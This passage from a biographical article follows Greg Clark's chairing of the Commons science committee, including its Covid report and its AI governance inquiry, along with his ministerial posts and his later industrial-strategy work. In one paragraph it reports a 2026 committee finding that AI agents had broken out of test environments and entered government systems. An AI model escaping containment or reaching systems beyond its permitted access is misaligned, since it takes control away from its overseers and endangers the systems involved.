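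Brady also said that the MPs had spoken only to Hunt's friends in government. This was unfair, as they had heard from many independent scientists and from Cummings, who had fallen out with the government by then. The disputed sentence was about failings in policy, though "redeemed" was a careless word to use so soon after so many deaths. Her complaint about the missing witnesses is much stronger. The University of Liverpool's *Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice backed report detailing impact of deaths* also stated that the committees had not consulted families, though its support is not fully independent because the bereaved families' group had backed the research. But families could have told the MPs things that officials could not, such as what happened when they rang the NHS helpline about a dying relative.

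Hunt defended the report on television by comparing the pandemic to a football match with "two very different halves". He said very serious errors had led to many tragedies in the first half, while the second included the vaccines, new treatments and the NHS's response. The comparison explained the praise for the vaccines, but not why the committees had not heard from any families. The Cabinet Office minister Steve Barclay declined eight times in one radio interview to apologise. He said ministers had followed the scientific advice available at the time, which was close to what the committees were criticising.

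Scientists also criticised the report. Marian Knight, an Oxford professor of maternal health, found no mention of pregnant women, although they made up a high proportion of the Covid-19 patients then in intensive care. Penny Ward of King's College London said it did not discuss antiviral drugs. Julian Tang, a virologist at Leicester, told the Science Media Centre (2021) that the later successes were "irrelevant to the early failure to control the virus".

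The Independent reported that ministers missed their 12 December deadline for a formal reply. The reply, *The government's response to the Health and Social Care Committee* (UK Government, 2022), came out in June, six months late. The MPs had never meant their own report to be the final account, and the public inquiry into the pandemic has since published it among its evidence.

### Levelling Up Secretary, July to September 2022

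A month later, as his government was collapsing, Johnson sacked Michael Gove as Secretary of State for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities and gave the job to Clark, whom he had removed from the cabinet three years earlier. "Levelling up" was Johnson's name for narrowing the gap between richer and poorer parts of the country. Clark knew the work because he had run the department in 2015–16 under its older name. He held the post for only about two months, until Liz Truss became Prime Minister on 6 September and replaced him with Simon Clarke.

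Clark's first term as chair of the science committee ended on 13 July 2022 and his second began on 11 October, according to Parliament's membership records, though some lists show him in post without a break from 2020 to 2024. Committee members Aaron Bell, a Conservative, and Carol Monaghan, of the SNP, led the committee between his terms, and Clark thanked them in a statement on his website.

Clark was able to return because the Commons had paused its search for a new chair when the Queen died on 8 September. Nominations were still open when he lost his cabinet post, according to Times Local News' *MP is back in the chair of Science Committee*. Nobody else stood, so there was no ballot. He told Times Higher Education that it was "full steam ahead" with the inquiries already under way, which covered nuclear power, the space industry and personal health data. The committee opened its inquiry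 into AI the same month.

### A new department and a new name

In February 2023 Rishi Sunak, who had succeeded Truss, broke up BEIS, the department Clark had been the first to lead. Sunak combined its science and research work with the digital part of the culture department to form the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which lasted until summer 2026.

Each government department is supposed to have a select committee to scrutinise it, but committees do not automatically change when departments do. Hansard Society's *What happens to Select Committees when Government Departments change?* describes two ways to match them. The Commons can create a new committee, which needs new members and an election for the chair, or it can change the name and remit of an old one, which keeps its members and chair. On 21 February, Clark's committee wrote to Penny Mordaunt, the Leader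 of the House, about the reorganisation, according to the record of its *Correspondence from the Committee to Rt Hon Penny Mordaunt MP* (2023).

On 27 March the Commons agreed to turn the science committee into the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee from 26 April, with 11 members as before. The order, in Parallel Parliament's *Delegated Legislation* (2023), treated everything the old committee had done as the work of the new one. Clark therefore stayed in the chair without another election, and the AI inquiry did not have to start again.

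The committee's remit grew when its name changed. On paper, the old committee had covered only the Government Office for Science, the small office that supports the chief scientific adviser, and associated public bodies. In practice it could look at science in any department, as CaSE's *Election campaigns underway to choose the next chair of the S&T Committee* had pointed out years before. This allowed the committee under Clark to question the Health Secretary about testing. The new committee's formal job was to scrutinise a whole department, DSIT, which had its own cabinet minister, a large research budget and responsibility for the government's AI policy.

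## 2022–2026: the AI inquiry, leaving Parliament and later work

### The twelve challenges

The science committee opened its AI inquiry on 20 October 2022, nine days after Clark returned to the chair and about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee examined how AI was affecting society and the economy, considered whether and how the government should regulate it, and assessed the government's plans. Over the next nineteen months the MPs questioned 33 witnesses, received more than 100 written submissions, and visited Boston, Washington and Brussels.

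The government set out those plans in a white paper in March 2023. It listed five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The principles had no legal force, though ministers expected to introduce a duty later for regulators to have "due regard" to them.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), on 31 August. The MPs used a paragraph written by ChatGPT as their introduction, then disclosed this and offered the paragraph as evidence that AI was "not yet a perfect substitute" for the usual way of doing things. They also identified twelve challenges that any system of AI governance would have to meet. Their final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), suggested an answer to each.

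| Challenge | Problem (2023) | Suggested answer (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI can introduce or repeat unfair treatment | Independent tests before use, and published figures on bias |
| Privacy | AI can identify people and use their data in ways the public does not want | Detailed guidance from regulators, with bans or penalties for breaches |
| Misrepresentation | People can fake someone's behaviour, opinions or character | Action against the fakers and against platforms that are slow to remove fakes |
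| Access to data | Few organisations hold the very large datasets needed | A possible national bank of anonymised public data |
| Access to compute | Few organisations have enough computing power | A study of a national computing cluster for researchers and start-ups |
| Black box | Some models cannot explain their results | Accept this, and test the results |
| Open source | Open code aids transparency, but closed code may make harms easier to regulate | A market with room for both |
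| Copyright | Some models use other people's work | Licences, and payment for past infringements |
| Liability | It is unclear who answers for harm that a third party does with AI | Guidance on existing law, and new law where needed |
| Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | Education, and a review of future skills |
| International coordination | AI crosses borders | Cooperation on safety, without a global regime |
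| Existential | Some people think AI threatens human life | A job mainly for national security bodies |

The MPs called these answers provisional, and some were more specific than others. The answer on copyright was specific enough to upset AI companies, since it involved paying for past use of copyrighted work and probably setting up a new authority, but the answer on open source mostly avoided making a choice.

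### Clark's speech of June 2023

Clark made his own views clear in a Commons debate on 29 June 2023, two months before the interim report, though he said it would be wrong to pre-empt the committee's conclusions. The speech is in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), a page of his contributions in the Commons that year.

Clark agreed with the government that existing regulators were the right starting point for regulating AI. The medicines regulator, for instance, already had years of experience supervising clinical trials, which it could apply to drugs discovered using AI. He wanted regulators to develop a joint approach, with help from a well-funded central team, so that rules would be consistent across sectors.

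Clark was more worried about opaque models. Scientists test hypotheses against data in public, but an AI system may reach an accurate conclusion for reasons that nobody can see. Clark called this "a profound challenge to the scientific method". His example was the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software. Because the algorithm was proprietary, the National Physical Laboratory had looked for racial bias by comparing the software's outputs, and Clark said the laboratory had found no evidence of any. Dawn Butler, a Labour member of his committee, interrupted to say that the police's own report did show bias, particularly in identifying black and Asian women. Clark conceded that nobody could take the answer for granted. Their disagreement poses a problem for the committee's later advice to rely on testing outputs, because people can still dispute what the tests show.

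He pointed out that many AI developers were small firms started by one talented person, and that they needed data and computing power, most of which was held by very large companies. He saw "a great danger" that power would end up with a handful of companies and that competitors would then find it very hard to enter the market. He said competition regulators would have to watch closely and the government was right to consider a public computing facility. The committee dealt with market power under data, computing and open source rather than giving it a separate heading among the twelve.

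In the speech, Clark also discussed warnings of catastrophe from AI. That month Matt Clifford, a government adviser, had said that within two years AI might be able to "kill many humans". Clark did not name him, but told MPs, "It is important to keep a cool head on these matters." He thought much of the talk of disaster was speculative and ahead of "any known pathway". He accepted that there were important threats, and thought the right response to warnings of disaster was calm analysis and concrete proposals. He also agreed with Labour's Darren Jones that there was time to regulate, but not much.

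The disaster did not happen within two years, so Clark was right to be wary of that timetable. His point about pathways now looks weaker. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to MPs, the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) warned that the most advanced AI agents could increasingly act on their own, and announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reported that agents had already broken out of test environments and entered government systems. These incidents were far less serious than mass death, but they involved the sort of loss of control that sounded like fiction to many MPs in 2023.

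David Davis, a fellow Conservative, then asked about China. He said he thought it wanted to be involved and that international rules would be futile without it. Clark replied that regulation "should be a global initiative", although allies such as the United States and Japan should cooperate more closely on security. He cited human cloning as grounds for optimism, saying that as far as he knew every country had acted against it, and that he thought someone in China was in jail for attempting it. Clark seems to have meant He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of embryos rather than cloned anyone, and who had left prison the year before. The example still partly supports Clark's argument, because China did punish a scientist for doing something that other countries also considered unacceptable. But governments had little to gain from cloning people, whereas they expect AI to bring them a great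 deal of money and military power.

By May 2024 the committee had become more doubtful than Clark had been about a global system of AI governance. It was "unconvinced" that such a system was realistic or desirable, and thought some differences between countries were healthy competition.

### The call for a Bill

In its interim report, the committee recommended including "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws for the coming session of Parliament. At a minimum, the Bill would create the "due regard" duty that the white paper had promised. The government would also check whether any regulator needed new powers.

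The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's main argument was that the government had little time to legislate. The session beginning in November 2023 would be the last before the general election. If the government did not legislate then, the MPs thought a new law was unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. By then other countries would have written the rules. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk, and companies might come to treat it as the world standard. The committee compared this with the EU's data protection law, GDPR, which had become so established that other countries found it difficult to diverge from it.

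Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, had told MPs in July that the government could probably do much of what was needed without legislation, at least at first, by getting access to models and testing them. Some committee witnesses also disliked the European approach. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK called it "a model of how not to do it".

The committee had good reason to ask ministers to keep a modest promise, but it is less clear how so small a Bill would have limited the influence of EU rules. A duty to pay due regard to some principles would bind regulators but put no direct obligation on AI companies. Companies selling in Europe would have had to follow the EU's rules anyway.

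The King's Speech of 7 November 2023 contained no AI Bill. Clark called this "disappointing" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) and warned that by 2025 it might be too late for the British approach to become the international standard.

Two days later he raised it in the Commons with Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. She was reporting on the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the US, the EU and China had signed a joint statement. Clark congratulated her and asked her to "think again" about a Bill, so that other people did not set the rules. He said that the summit had concentrated on the most advanced models, and that the risks of AI already in use needed attention too.

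Donelan replied that it was right not to "rush to legislate", because the government first had to understand the risks properly. She accepted that Britain would have to legislate eventually, but said much was possible without a law in the meantime. As an example, she cited the summit, which had just secured an agreement to test models before release.

### The final report and the missing law

The final report appeared on 28 May 2024, after Sunak had called an election for 4 July. The MPs no longer asked for an immediate Bill, but said the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if regulators' existing powers and AI companies' voluntary promises proved insufficient. They wanted ministers to set criteria for deciding to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and to tell Parliament every quarter whether those criteria had been met.

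The change came partly because that Parliament had no time left for a Bill. The committee could still have told the next government to introduce one at once, but it made a conditional recommendation instead. Clark had already softened his position by February, when the government agreed to review regulators' powers and conceded that it might eventually need an AI law. He said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step towards addressing AI governance* that it was right to keep legislation "under review".

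The committee was more critical of the £10 million the government had announced to help regulators deal with AI. The MPs calculated that if 14 regulators split the money equally, each share would equal about 0.0085 per cent of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The sum was small for that many regulators, although a company's turnover is a poor guide to what they need. The MPs suggested a levy on the industry.

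They had also seen reports that some developers were not giving the government's new AI Safety Institute access to models before release. If the reports were true, they undercut Donelan's best argument for waiting. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Clark wanted the next government to "publicly name" any company that held back its models. He also said the next government should be ready to "legislate quickly" if any regulator turned out to lack the powers it needed.

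Labour won the election, and its reply to the committee, published on 10 January 2025, went further than the committee's report. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) says ministers agreed that an AI law was necessary and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. They also promised to give the Safety Institute a basis in law. They did not take up Clark's idea of naming companies. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, they explained that many details of the institute's work with developers were commercially sensitive.

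By early December 2026 the UK still had no general AI law. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* criticised the lack of a Bill or consultation some 20 months after Labour first mentioned legislation in July 2024. The King's Speech of May 2026 left AI out again, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted.

Parliament has passed narrower measures. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, lets ministers make regulations on illegal AI-generated content and on the use of AI services to commit certain offences, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in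 the world and test their systems.

That clause could deal with the access problem Clark's committee had raised in 2024. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of legal powers to examine models as one of ten gaps in Britain's defences. The government, however, wanted international agreement before a dedicated AI law. It planned to seek common standards in 2027, when Britain would chair the G20 group of large economies, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In 2023 Clark had wanted Britain to legislate early so that it could influence other countries.

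### Leaving Parliament, and the end of DSIT

Clark announced in May 2024 that he would not stand again, after 19 years as an MP. In July the Liberal Democrat Mike Martin won Tunbridge Wells, which had been Conservative since the constituency's creation in 1974.

As he left Parliament, Clark told Research Professional News that "the jury's out" on whether a new government should keep DSIT. He worried that a specialised department would cut science off from the rest of government. BEIS, which he had run, combined business, energy and science, but by 2024 each was in a different department.

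Clark explained the problem in *An integrative approach is paramount*, an article he wrote after the election, using electric and self-driving vehicles as his example. A company developing them might have to deal with the departments for business, transport, energy, science and local government, as well as the Treasury. He did not want innovative firms sent on "a wild goose chase through Whitehall".

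Soon after becoming Prime Minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham broke up DSIT and divided its work among the Cabinet Office, the culture department and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. This reunited science with business, much as in Clark's time. Chi Onwurah, Clark's Labour successor as chair of the science committee, saw merit in spreading science and technology across government, but she also feared fragmented policy and overloaded departments (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). Her committee, which had been renamed to match DSIT, remained after the breakup, and she said she had received assurances that its work would continue.

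### The return of industrial strategy

When he left Parliament, Clark also "strongly" supported Labour's plan for an industrial strategy. His own had lasted little more than three years before a Conservative successor dropped it in 2021 and abolished the independent council Clark had set up to monitor it. Clark later told MPs he understood that the Treasury had been behind the decision.

His objection was that a strategy is useful only if it lasts, because businesses and universities plan years ahead and need to know what the government intends. He found it "puzzling" that some Conservatives thought industrial strategy was not their concern. No chief executive, he wrote, could tell shareholders that the company had no plan and would improvise. The comparison doesn't fully answer the usual Conservative objection, which is that ministers are bad at predicting which industries will succeed and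 risk taxpayers' money when they try. It works better as an argument for consistency, since even a government that wants to leave industry alone has to decide on taxes, training and research.

Labour published its industrial strategy in June 2025, with eight priority sectors. Clark joined the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, an independent body that advises on the strategy and monitors its progress. The council's members come from business, universities and trade unions. He also became executive chair of the University of Warwick's Innovation District and chair of WMG, the university's manufacturing research group. He chairs SCI, the Society of Chemical Industry, and has a role at the Japan Society, which promotes ties between Britain and Japan.

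On 28 April 2026 Clark and three colleagues from the council gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee (*Industrial Strategy*, 2026). He was glad that Britain had an industrial strategy again, but thought the government was moving too slowly. High energy prices were already hurting manufacturers, and the scheme to reduce them would not start until the following year. The council had argued for a stronger scheme that started earlier, and its members had "pretty robust exchanges" with ministers about it.

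He was also impatient about the council's legal status. Labour had promised to establish it by statute, which would prevent a future minister from closing it without going back to Parliament, but had not done so nearly a year after the strategy came out. Clark could see no obstacle, because almost everyone agreed with the idea. "The Government have many problems, but this should not be one of them," he said. When an MP asked what ministers had meant by saying that the council should not assess the effects of policies every year, Clark called it "standard Whitehall boilerplate" for keeping outsiders from judging the government's work, and suggested that the council would say what it thought anyway.

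Much of his evidence was about getting departments to work together. He praised DSIT, which was abolished three months later, and UKRI, the national research funding body, for taking up the strategy, but ministers in other departments hardly mentioned it in their speeches. He said businesses should not have to do "Kremlinology" to work out which department's policy would win, and that the strategy ought to settle such disputes. He wanted more attention to suppliers, after a cyber-attack on Jaguar Land Rover had put smaller firms in its supply chain at risk of going unpaid. He also wanted to look beyond the eight sectors to industries such as hospitality and food, where productivity is less glamorous but many people work.

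At the hearing, Clark returned to the subject of regulators but did not discuss AI. He said a small company with a new product could find the number of regulators "forbidding". The government had set up a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals, and Clark thought it should help firms navigate regulators across government, not only those in DSIT's field.
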